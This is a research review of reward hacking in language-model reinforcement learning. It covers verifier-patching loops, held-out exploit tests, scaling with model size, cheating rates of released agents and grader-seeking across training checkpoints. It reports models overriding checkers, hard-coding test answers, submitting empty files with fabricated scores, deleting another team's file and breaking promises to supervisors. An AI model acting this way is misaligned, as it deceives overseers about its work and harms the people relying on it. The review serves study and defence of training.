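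The test on unseen exploits used HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. In the arithmetic game, the fine-tuned models had learned to override the function that checked their answers. On HumanEval, a judging model checked for a different exploit, programs that return the answers to the visible tests. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed those tests, the share using this exploit rose from 4% before any training to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 3% to 38%. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. Rates on harder LeetCode problems were lower, between 10% and 14%.

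*Countdown-Code* concludes that the models learned a general disposition to exploit rather than a specific technique. The results partly support this, since the exploit on HumanEval differs from the one that earned reward. But the untrained models already used the HumanEval exploit occasionally, so training made an existing behaviour more common rather than producing a new one. The exploit rates also count only solutions that pass, so they could rise partly because a model got worse at honest programming. In a further run, the researchers penalised exploitation during reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B's exploit rate on HumanEval was as low as 15%, which is some evidence that rewarding the exploit mattered.

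*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on data with a much higher proportion of exploits. The data consisted of conversations in which an assistant exploits flawed scoring on harmless tasks, many of them unrelated to computing, and *Countdown-Code* notes that most of the examples were deliberately chosen exploits. The models went on to exploit unfamiliar and more realistic tasks, and some also showed other misaligned behaviour. This shows that training on examples of exploits can lead models to exploit new tasks, but these models did not discover the original exploits through reward.

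Two other studies tested models on tasks that differed from those in training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that a model trained only to exploit coding rewards also became more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy also made a model exploit coding tasks more often, with the rate rising from 4.2% to 28.3%.

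Liu and colleagues trained a policy only on their historical rule systems, then tested it on the two sets of systems with planted loopholes. The best checkpoint's recall was more than 15 percentage points higher than that of policies trained directly on those two sets. This is good evidence that practice at finding loopholes can carry over to new settings. The size of the gain is less certain because it comes from the best of several checkpoints, and the new systems may contain the same kinds of loopholes as the historical ones.

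### Repairing some exploits and testing others

In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues built a three-role loop to test repairs. A *hacker* tries to get full reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, a *fixer* changes the verifier to block the exploit. A *solver* then attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the repair only if the solver passes. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after a set number of iterations.

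The hacker is a language model prompted to cheat. It can read summaries of its recent failures, but its weights never change. The experiment therefore tests the patches but doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would find a way around them.

The first set of tasks came from KernelBench, where the goal is to write programs that run faster than a reference program on a graphics processor. Zhong and colleagues collected 15 exploit strategies from public reports by other teams and withheld them from the loop. Some interfere with the speed measurement, and others skip part of the required computation. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, received a description of one strategy at a time and tried to carry it out. Of its 133 usable attempts, 62% succeeded against the original verifier and none succeeded against the final one.

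The researchers also varied whether the hacker could read the verifier's code and whether fixers working on different tasks could share repairs.

| Set-up | When the loop's hacker gave up | Held-out attacks that worked | Attacks without a hint that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | Not applicable | 62% | 76% |
| No code access, no sharing | Iteration 2 | 52% | 20% |
| No code access, sharing | Iteration 5 | 6% | 0% |
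| Code access, no sharing | Iteration 8 | 2% | 0% |
| Code access and sharing | Still finding exploits at the end | 0% | 0% |

The set-up with neither advantage shows the risk of ending patching when new exploits stop appearing. Its hacker stopped finding exploits after two iterations and the task was classified as robust, yet 52% of the held-out attacks still worked. The repairs did not change the success rates of attacks by another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which stayed at 44% with a hint and 61% without one.

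The fall to 0% is impressive, but it was measured on a single verifier that all the KernelBench tasks share. Even if the 133 attempts were independent, they could all have failed with a true success rate of up to about 2%. A training run makes far more attempts, and the policy could learn from any that succeeded, whereas the attacks in this test had no feedback from the repaired verifier.

Results were much weaker on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, where an agent does varied jobs on a computer. Zhong and colleagues used eight strategies proposed by human researchers, all of which tamper with software that the verifier depends on. When attackers were given these strategies as hints, the repairs lowered their success rate from 50% to 39%, and at least one of the eight strategies still worked on 92% of the tasks. Without hints, the success rate fell further, from 39% to 17%.

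One set of repairs may have helped attackers. When the hacker couldn't read the verifier's code but fixers shared their repairs, the success rate of held-out attacks rose from 43% to 51%, excluding attempts that solved the task honestly. Zhong and colleagues think the loop's hacker never tried this kind of attack, so the fixers left it unblocked while adding new code that it could exploit.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* also reports that training a defence on one class of exploit can reduce another, but by less than when that other class is included in training. A defence trained only on sycophancy reduced the exploitation of coding tasks from 61.3% to 48.2%. Training it on coding, sycophancy and overlong answers together brought the rate down to 21.4%.

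### Repairs that reject correct solutions

A verifier that rejects everything stops every exploit, so researchers also need to measure how many correct solutions still pass. On KernelBench, the loop's final verifier rejected every honest attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. To save computation, Zhong and colleagues had used a fixed reference solution as the solver. That solution never used a standard programming tool that the task's instructions recommend, so the loop did not detect when repairs disabled the tool.

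The researchers then showed the fixer a correct solution that the verifier had rejected and asked for the smallest possible change. The relaxed verifier passed 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude's, and it still rejected the held-out attacks. The reported result of 0% successful attacks with little loss of correct solutions therefore depends on this extra repair, made after the loop had ended.

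At an earlier stage, the attack rate was low because the checks were too strict. After five iterations, only 5% of the held-out attacks worked, but no correct solutions passed. When the researchers relaxed the checks in that version, 41% of the held-out attacks worked.

On Terminal Bench, a language model acted as the solver and caught many faulty repairs, but the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76% to 65%. In one debugging task, the new tests stopped a fake result but also rejected a legitimate change to the calculation.

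### Isolating the verifier first

An October 2026 follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, moved the verifier to a separate computing environment before starting the loop and copied over only the files needed for scoring. A weaker model then searched for remaining exploits and closed them. The table shows how often attempts by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

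| Type of attempt | Original | After isolation | After isolation and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with public exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with access to the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Most of the improvement against public exploits came from isolation. Without it, 15 iterations of repair reduced the exploits' success rate only to 82.0%, a small improvement similar to June's. The eight hints were the same as in June, and they were held out from the repairing model because the loop never received them. But they may not have been held out from the people who designed the defence, since they were already public when the follow-up appeared and they attack the kind of access that isolation removes.

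Once the verifier was isolated, attacks with hints succeeded less often than attacks without them. The hints described the environment before this change and may have misled the attacker. A fixed list of held-out exploits can become too easy a test after a large patch, so researchers should also run attacks without hints.

Attackers that could read the verifier's code still succeeded often after all the repairs. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 71.6% of the tasks. A policy in training usually can't read this code, but it learns from thousands of rewards, so it has more information than an attacker with neither code nor feedback. The results with and without code access may roughly indicate the range to expect for a policy, but only training one can show where it would fall.

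The follow-up also suggests that repairing one exploit at a time reveals flaws that an initial search misses. When the attacker instead collected up to 15 successful attacks before the fixer made a single repair, Claude Opus 5 with code access could still exploit the verifier in 83.3% of attempts, compared with 63.1% after repeated rounds. Dropping the checks that protected correct solutions lowered the single-repair figure to 72.5%, but also lowered the share of honest attempts that passed from 93.8% to 83.0%.

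The same approach reduced attacks on 155 SETA tasks from the Terminal Wrench collection by Bercovich and colleagues. Claude Opus 5's success rate with public exploits as hints fell from 98.7% to 15.9%. On KernelBench, attacks with hints fell from 67.9% to zero, but those hints summarised exploits from the researchers' own preliminary repair runs, so the result is not a comparable held-out test. The original 15 public strategies would have been a more independent check.

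### Did the model already know the exploit?

A model may already know a held-out exploit from earlier training. Language models train on large amounts of public text, including discussions of programming tricks and reports of reward hacking. A model may therefore succeed on a held-out class by remembering an exploit instead of working it out.

Remembering known exploits would affect the two kinds of experiment differently. If a policy remembers an exploit that its trainers held out, its success shows that training made it more willing to use old knowledge, not that it can discover new flaws. If the model that repairs a verifier remembers the public attacks, it may block those but fail to block unfamiliar ones. Whether the attacker remembers an exploit matters less when it is given a full description anyway.

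Zhong and colleagues argue that no information leaked to the loop on KernelBench because the public reports came from other teams and predated the repair runs. But earlier publication makes it more likely that a report was in the model's training data. The reports' dates should instead be compared with the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Flash* page gives January 2025 as the cutoff for the model that acted as both hacker and fixer. Several of the KernelBench reports date from July 2025 or later, and the two Terminal Bench reports date from March and April 2026. The model is unlikely to have memorised those reports, though it may have known the underlying tricks from older sources.

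Cutoff dates are also approximate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* page lists a cutoff of March 2026 but notes that the model's knowledge of some subjects may end in January 2025.

Training on texts about exploits can also affect how often a model uses them. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. The models then exploited rewards more or less often, depending on the texts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* notes that such documents may already be in ordinary training data. Two models could therefore behave differently on the same held-out class because they were trained on different texts about reward hacking.

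Computer security researchers face the same problem when they test whether AI models can find or exploit known vulnerabilities. *PentestEval* (2025) compares results on vulnerabilities made public before a model's cutoff with results on later or undisclosed ones. Much better results on the older vulnerabilities would suggest that the model is recalling them, although they might also be easier. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes another check that removes names, comments and file paths from the code but keeps the vulnerability. This prevents a model from recognising the code by its labels, but the model may still remember the general strategy.

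Reward-hacking researchers could use both checks and give the original model as many attempts at the held-out class as the trained policy gets. If only the trained policy succeeds, training made a difference, but it may have brought out something the model already knew. To test for discovery, researchers would need a loophole whose mechanism they invented after the model's knowledge cutoff, and a prompt that doesn't hint at how to exploit it.

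## Do more capable models find new exploits more often?

Nobody seems to have compared the rediscovery rate across models of different sizes, so this question has no direct answer yet. Several groups have trained small and large models against the same flawed reward, mostly without patching it. The large models exploited the flaw more than the small ones in some of these experiments, about as much in others, and less in the rest.

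### Sudden shifts in larger networks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, carried out one of the first systematic studies of capability and reward hacking. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments: motorway traffic, a pandemic, a patient with diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. For each flawed reward they also defined a true reward, which the policy never received. They varied four things that can make a policy more capable:

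- the size of its neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000
- the number of training steps
- how finely it could control its actions
- how accurately it could observe its environment

With five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of these cases, it fell abruptly at a particular network size, where the policy switched strategies. For instance, one traffic reward measured the average speed of all vehicles. Small networks learned to merge a self-driving car into the traffic with little disruption. Larger networks learned to block the on-ramp, the exploit that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tried to prevent. A developer who had tested only small networks would have had little warning of this exploit.

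Larger networks did not lower the true reward in the other four cases. In one version of Riverraid, the policy earned reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Some agents exploited a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, but the overall trend with network size was still positive.

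Pan and colleagues didn't patch any rewards, and their policies learned each task from scratch. A language model starts reinforcement learning with a good deal of knowledge of both legitimate methods and tricks, so its size can affect the result in more ways.

### Ability and inclination

A model may never exploit its reward because it can't find an exploit, or because it can find one but isn't inclined to use it, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, EleutherAI's two fine-tuned models were about equally able to use unseen exploits when asked, but one used them far more often without being asked.

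In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied the same distinction by varying how hard it was to win honestly and how hard it was to cheat. They planted exploits in 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship, and wrote software that detects when a model uses one. In a single-player game, the exploit might be a bug in the game's code or a file that contains the answer. They tested existing models and did not train them.

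Most models used the planted exploits more often when the games became harder. The hardest version of Wordle, for instance, allowed two guesses instead of six. In a separate experiment, models cheated less as the researchers made the answer file harder to find. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location, and at the hardest, the researchers encrypted the file and surrounded it with decoys. Two models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file in every run when the prompt gave its location and in none when they had to search for it. A test that used only the harder levels would have made both models seem honest.

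A more capable model should win the games more easily, which gives it less reason to cheat, but it should also find the hidden file more easily, which gives it more opportunity. The cheating rate could therefore rise or fall.

In the full benchmark of 12 models, cheating was only weakly related to skill. GPT-5.4 cheated in 8.5% of runs on average and Grok 4.1 Fast in 28.5%, although both won about half of the games they played honestly. The correlation between the cheating rate and the honest win rate is 0.33, and it drops to 0.08 without Gemma 4, the weakest player. The honest win rate is an imperfect measure of skill because it leaves out the games in which a model cheated, and those may have been the games it was losing.

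Both effects also occur in reinforcement learning. With GRPO, an exploit that earns the only reward in a group of eight rollouts has an advantage of about 2.5. If a larger model also solves the problem honestly in five of the other seven, the exploit's advantage is only about 0.5. The larger model would have to try the exploit nearly five times as often to reinforce it equally. But on problems that neither model can solve, the exploit's advantage is about 2.5 for both, and the model that tries it more often will probably learn it sooner.

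The effect of capability therefore depends on the tasks. If developers keep the same tasks while their models improve, honest work earns more reward and exploits offer less of an advantage. Developers who give each new model harder tasks may lose this benefit. The same applies after a patch, because the advantage of the next exploit also depends on how much reward honest work earns.

### The same flawed reward at several sizes

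Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that larger models exploited a weak judge about as readily as a smaller model did. They trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the policy's newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected.

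At all three sizes, this share of false credit began at about 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The three stronger judges rated the larger models' answers higher, but false credit made up a similar share of their new gains. The study had only one run per size, so it could have missed a modest difference.

The kinds of mistakes GPT-4o-mini made may explain why model size mattered so little. In the 7B runs, its most common error was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. It also often accepted answers that were merely on the right topic. A policy needs little skill to benefit from such mistakes, so a larger model has no great advantage in finding them.

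Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with the 7B model. The share of false credit on medical questions then stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Replacing the judge is similar to a patch, but they did not try it with the larger models, which might have found errors that the 7B model missed.

The better judge did not fix a flaw in the criteria. Most of them rewarded an answer for including something, and few penalised mistakes or padding. Judges who did not use the criteria preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the medical questions. The same problem had been worse with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so it was not a new exploit.

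Larger models exploited their rewards less in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the answer and favoured refusals. A second also gave credit for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a keyword check for things visible in the image. The researchers used a much larger model from the same family to judge which answers were exploits.

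| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Form and answer keywords | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Form, answer keywords and image keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The exploit rate fell with model size under every reward, though 11.9% of answers were still exploits in the best condition. Part of the fall may not come from reinforcement learning, since a larger model is likely to be better at the task before training. But training still created new failures at 32B. Under the first two rewards, exploits were more common among answers that had gained reward through training than among answers in general.

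Of the studies that compare model sizes, this one comes closest to testing patches. Adding answer keywords made blanket refusal less rewarding and cut the exploit rate by 40% at 2B, 50% at 4B, 24% at 8B and 35% at 32B. The reductions show no clear trend with model size.

Adding image keywords then created a new loophole, because a policy could earn points by naming objects without using them in its reasoning. The exploit rate rose by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points, and the rise was the same at 32B as at 2B. The larger models exploited their rewards less overall, but they seem to have used the new loophole about as much as the smaller ones. The differences are small enough that chance could have hidden a trend. Each reward was used in a separate training run from the same starting model, so no policy went through a sequence of patches.

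Yao and colleagues also tested models where honest work earned no reward, by heavily rewarding one exact refusal phrase and penalising every other answer. As model size rose from 2B to 8B parameters, the exploit rate stayed at 48% to 53% with the GRPO algorithm and 67% to 68% with RLOO, but fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO. The GRPO and RLOO results fit the idea that larger models usually exploit less because they earn more reward from honest work, but the DAPO result means this can't be the whole explanation.

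A larger model can also get stuck on a low-scoring exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted simple grid-based safety tests into text and trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them. One is a boat race that gives points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. At every size, the policy learned to step on and off a single arrow. The 7B and 14B models each earned about 22 points this way and made almost no progress round the track, although completing laps would have earned about 50. The policies never tried a full lap during training, so GRPO had nothing better to reinforce.

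In another test, a shortcut crosses a square where the reward deducts points only while a supervisor is present, but the true score always deducts them. In the two 7B runs that made progress, the policy's true score reached about 10 and its reward about 25. At 14B, the true score reached about 25 and the reward about 40. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower at 14B, but it is 15 points at both sizes in their rounded figures. The larger model apparently became better at reaching the goal while still taking the shortcut. None of the models showed such a gap before training. The 14B runs ended before the policy had settled, and the researchers did not patch either loophole.

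### Comparing released models

Some of the strongest released models cheat the least. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It counts both crossing a boundary and tampering with the scorer as cheating. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

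| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which also lists open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst.

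These results are evidence against the idea that cheating always increases with capability. They don't show that capability reduces cheating either, because the companies trained their models in different ways. Astra's low rate could come from its safety training, from cleaner training environments or from honest work being easy for it. The developers of the leading models keep their training methods private, so outsiders can't isolate the effect of optimising a reward, which is why Çağatan and Zhao trained their own small models.

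The UK government's AI Security Institute draws a similar conclusion from its cybersecurity tests. In The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute attributes cheating largely to the details of how a developer trains a model, including alignment training, as well as to capability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports the institute's cheating rates for three successive OpenAI models, each tested in 475 runs. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

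GPT-5.6 Sol looks typical in one organisation's tests, but Forkast reports that another evaluator, METR, detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model METR had evaluated before.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, warns against comparing such results directly, because organisations use different test procedures and judges and allow different numbers of attempts. It also concludes that researchers still know too little about how capability relates to safety. Gray Swan avoids part of this problem by running the same scenarios on every model, but the models still differ in how they were trained.

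Those differences can matter much more than model size. In *Countdown-Code*, training led Qwen3-8B to exploit the game in most rollouts, but the same training had almost no such effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

Tests of released models also provide little evidence about rediscovery, even when the comparison is fair, because they only measure how often a finished model cheats. The testers don't close a loophole and retrain the model to see what it does next.

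### The missing experiment

To measure how capability affects rediscovery, researchers would have to train several sizes of one model family through several rounds of identical patches. None of the studies above did this. SocioHack patched repeatedly, but it trained too briefly between patches to give a rediscovery rate.

Giving every model the same patches is difficult because models of different sizes may exploit different loopholes. If researchers patched whatever each model exploited, the models would soon face different verifiers. Researchers could instead close the exploit class that reached onset in the most runs across all sizes. The rediscovery rate should then include only the runs that had been using that exploit. The other runs could serve as a placebo control, since the patch closed nothing they had used. The patches must also hold against the largest model, because verifiers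 repaired by a weaker model have sometimes failed against a stronger attacker.

Because honest success rates can differ with model size, the experiment should be run in two versions. In one, all sizes train on the same problems. In the other, each size trains on problems chosen so that all sizes start with the same honest success rate, such as 20% under the patched verifier. If larger models rediscover exploits more often only on the matched problems, they are probably better at finding exploits, and the reward they earn from honest solutions hides this on the shared problems. If size makes no difference on the matched problems but larger models rediscover exploits less often on the shared ones, honest reward is the likely reason. The loophole should be equally easy to use on every problem, or matching the problems would also change how hard the exploit is to find.

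Before each round, researchers should sample the starting policy with its ordinary prompt and, separately, with a prompt that asks it to look for exploits. If a larger model finds more exploits than a smaller one when asked, but uses no more of them under the ordinary prompt, it is better at finding exploits but no more inclined to use them.

The computing time required is probably the main reason nobody has done this. With ten runs per size, a result of three rediscoveries at one size and six at another could easily be chance. Telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence takes about 40 runs per size. The 32B run by Mahmoud and colleagues used 32 processors for about four days, so 40 such runs would need roughly 123,000 processor-hours for a single round. Forty runs like those of Lyu and colleagues, with 1.5 billion parameters, would need only about 190. Researchers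 could realistically run several rounds with models up to a few billion parameters, but given the abrupt shifts that Pan and colleagues saw, the trend might not continue in much larger models.

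## Does more reinforcement learning bring more exploits?

More reinforcement learning could lead to more exploits in three ways. A longer run gives the policy more chances to find an exploit and more time to strengthen any it has already found. It may also teach the policy a general habit of working out what earns reward. Of the three, only this habit would let the policy find new exploits with less compute from one round to the next.

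### More chances at the same rate

Suppose that in every ten training steps, 1% of the runs still free of exploits reach onset. The share of runs with an exploit after *n* steps is then

1 − 0.99^(*n*/10)

The table compares this constant rate with one that doubles after step 300.

| Training steps | Runs with an exploit, constant rate | Runs with an exploit, rate doubles after step 300 |
|---|---|---|
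| 300 | 26% | 26% |
| 600 | 45% | 60% |
| 1,200 | 70% | 88% |

At the constant rate, a policy at step 600 is no more likely to find an exploit in its next ten steps than it was at the start, but many more runs have found one by then. To detect a change in the rate, researchers should look only at runs that reach step 300 without an exploit. By step 600, 26% of these runs will have found one if the rate is constant, and 45% if it has doubled.

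Some earlier results could therefore reflect only extra chances to find an exploit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' diabetes repair failed only when training continued for much longer, and the list of exploits in SocioHack grew throughout 100 iterations.

In practice, the rate at which training finds exploits is unlikely to be constant. Within a run, each reward makes an exploit a little more common, so onset becomes more likely over time even if the policy learns no general habit of seeking exploits. From round to round, the rate should fall, as it did in the ice-hockey game, because researchers close the easiest exploits first. If a policy that keeps training across rounds finds exploits at a steady rate, it may be developing a stronger habit of seeking them, which offsets the shrinking supply.

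Honest progress also slows in long runs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems for up to 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted this curve to the results:

gain in pass rate = maximum gain / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the compute used so far, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, doubling the compute from *C*mid takes the model from half of its possible gain to two-thirds, and doubling it again takes it to 80%. With the paper's best method, an eight-billion-parameter model levelled off at a pass rate of about 61% on problems kept out of training. Exploits gain most on unsolved problems, so a long run could keep reinforcing them after honest progress has almost stopped.

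### Strengthening what already works

An exploit grows in proportion to how common it already is. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for this, which in simplified form is

change in probability = learning rate × current probability × effect of rewards + noise

A reward for one rollout also affects how likely similar rollouts become. Suppose an exploit becomes 5% more common at every training step. It would take about 142 steps to grow from 0.01% of rollouts to 10%, but only about 47 if it started at 1%.

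Strengthening can't create an exploit that the policy never produces, as Soubki and colleagues confirmed with a very small simulated policy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, is the best-known early study of training too long on one flawed reward. They optimised policies against one reward model and checked the results with a larger "gold" reward model. As a policy moved further from its starting point, its gold score rose at first and then fell, while the score it was trained on kept rising. The flawed reward model stayed the same throughout, so the study shows how much harm longer training can do with existing flaws, but not whether a policy would find new flaws faster after a repair.

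A patch that works should reverse the strengthening of the old exploit, because that exploit now earns less than the policy's other answers. Close variants may still be more likely because of the earlier training. A policy that has learned to write one empty phrase probably writes similar phrases more often too. If it quickly switches to one of those after the patch, it may still have no general habit of seeking reward. A better test of such a habit would leave open only a different kind of exploit, such as tampering with a file.

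### Comparing models with and without heavy reinforcement learning

In a test of 13 finished models, those trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited their tasks more often than the others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested the models on four kinds of six-step task on an isolated computer: processing data and training a small model on it, searching service logs, speeding up programs, and rebuilding records from scattered files. Thaman left some grading files within the models' reach, as public benchmarks often do, but did not plant exploits.

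In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 found a file of ready-made answers and copied the answers using two commands. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checks submissions, found that it never opens the trained model, and submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with made-up scores.

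The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which have the same architecture and pre-training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly by supervised fine-tuning and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of evaluations and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

Thaman describes 240 scored steps and 35 longer chains of tasks for each model, so these rates would mean about two exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero. Chance can't explain a gap that large. The results for each kind of task are harder to interpret, because V3 has a rate above zero in all four kinds, which would require at least four exploits rather than two.

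The comparison also can't show whether reinforcement learning made R1-Zero exploit more or fine-tuning suppressed exploits that V3 would otherwise have used. Testing their shared base model would help to settle this, but it was not among the 13 models tested. Results from two finished models also don't reveal whether exploitation kept rising during R1-Zero's training or levelled off early.

OpenAI's o1 and o3 allow a rough comparison of different amounts of reinforcement learning. According to Khatri and colleagues, o3 used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as o1. In Thaman's tests, o1 used exploits in 6.8% of evaluations and o3 in 11.8%. The increase is small for so much extra compute, and some of it could be chance. The two models also differ in other ways.

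Exploits became more common in longer chains of tasks. The rate rose moderately up to four steps, jumped at the fifth and then levelled off. The rise should have been smoother if each step simply added another chance to exploit. The fifth step is the first where a hidden check decides the result and the agent can't test its own work, which probably made shortcuts more attractive.

Difficulty had a similar effect. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks in which the same exploits were available but a typical honest solution took 23 commands instead of 12. All 13 models used exploits more often on the harder versions. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had used no exploits on the standard tasks, used them in 1.8% of evaluations.

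Thaman then hardened the environments by randomising intermediate results, checking each step, enforcing strict output formats and limiting access to files. Together, these measures cut the average exploit rate by 87.7%, from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved stayed at about 83%. The most effective single measure, stricter protection of the evaluation itself, cut exploits by 41.5%.

A patch that makes exploits rare in finished models may still fail when a policy trains against it. Thaman tested finished models and did not train any in the hardened environments. In Lyu and colleagues' first 24 runs, no class of exploit reached onset below 1.92 exploits per step. With 256 rollouts per step, the remaining exploit rate of 0.8% would produce about two per step, which is just above that level if they all belonged to one class and the verifier rewarded them all. The tasks in the two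 studies are too different for this to be a forecast.

### Do later checkpoints follow the grader more?

A policy can exploit its reward without a general habit of seeking reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) defines *reward-seeking* as actively reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on it. The boat that circled the lagoon exploited its reward but had no concept of reward. A coding model may seek reward without exploiting anything, for instance if it considers hard-coding answers but solves the problem properly because it expects a grader to notice the hard-coding.

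This makes reward-seeking hard to observe, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its users behave alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believe. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The researchers then calculated

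grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it

If a model uses a style in 70% of programs in the first case and 40% in the second, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents have to contrast the grader's preference with someone else's, because if they described only the grader's, a model might assume that users share it and adopt the style to please them.

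The researchers applied this test to several checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints tended to side more with the grader over both users and OpenAI's leadership. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, such as users and the leadership.

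In another evaluation, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish its task without the tool. This time the documents describe a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, in which one rewards finished tasks and the other prefers honesty.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
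|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. More training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded, but had not made it less honest in every case.

The trend comes from a single run, and its strength varied between evaluations. As a side effect, both sets of invented documents made the earlier checkpoint break far fewer promises, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that early checkpoints as well as late ones sometimes searched for the grading program, in up to a third of samples in some evaluations.

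Rewarding exploits seems to increase reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit coding tests. That version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less. If this effect is common, a policy that exploits its tests in the first round of training could start the next round more inclined to seek reward.

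In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking, or the o3 result may be specific to OpenAI's training. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, considers reward-seeking widespread in current models, but the Olmo result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce it.

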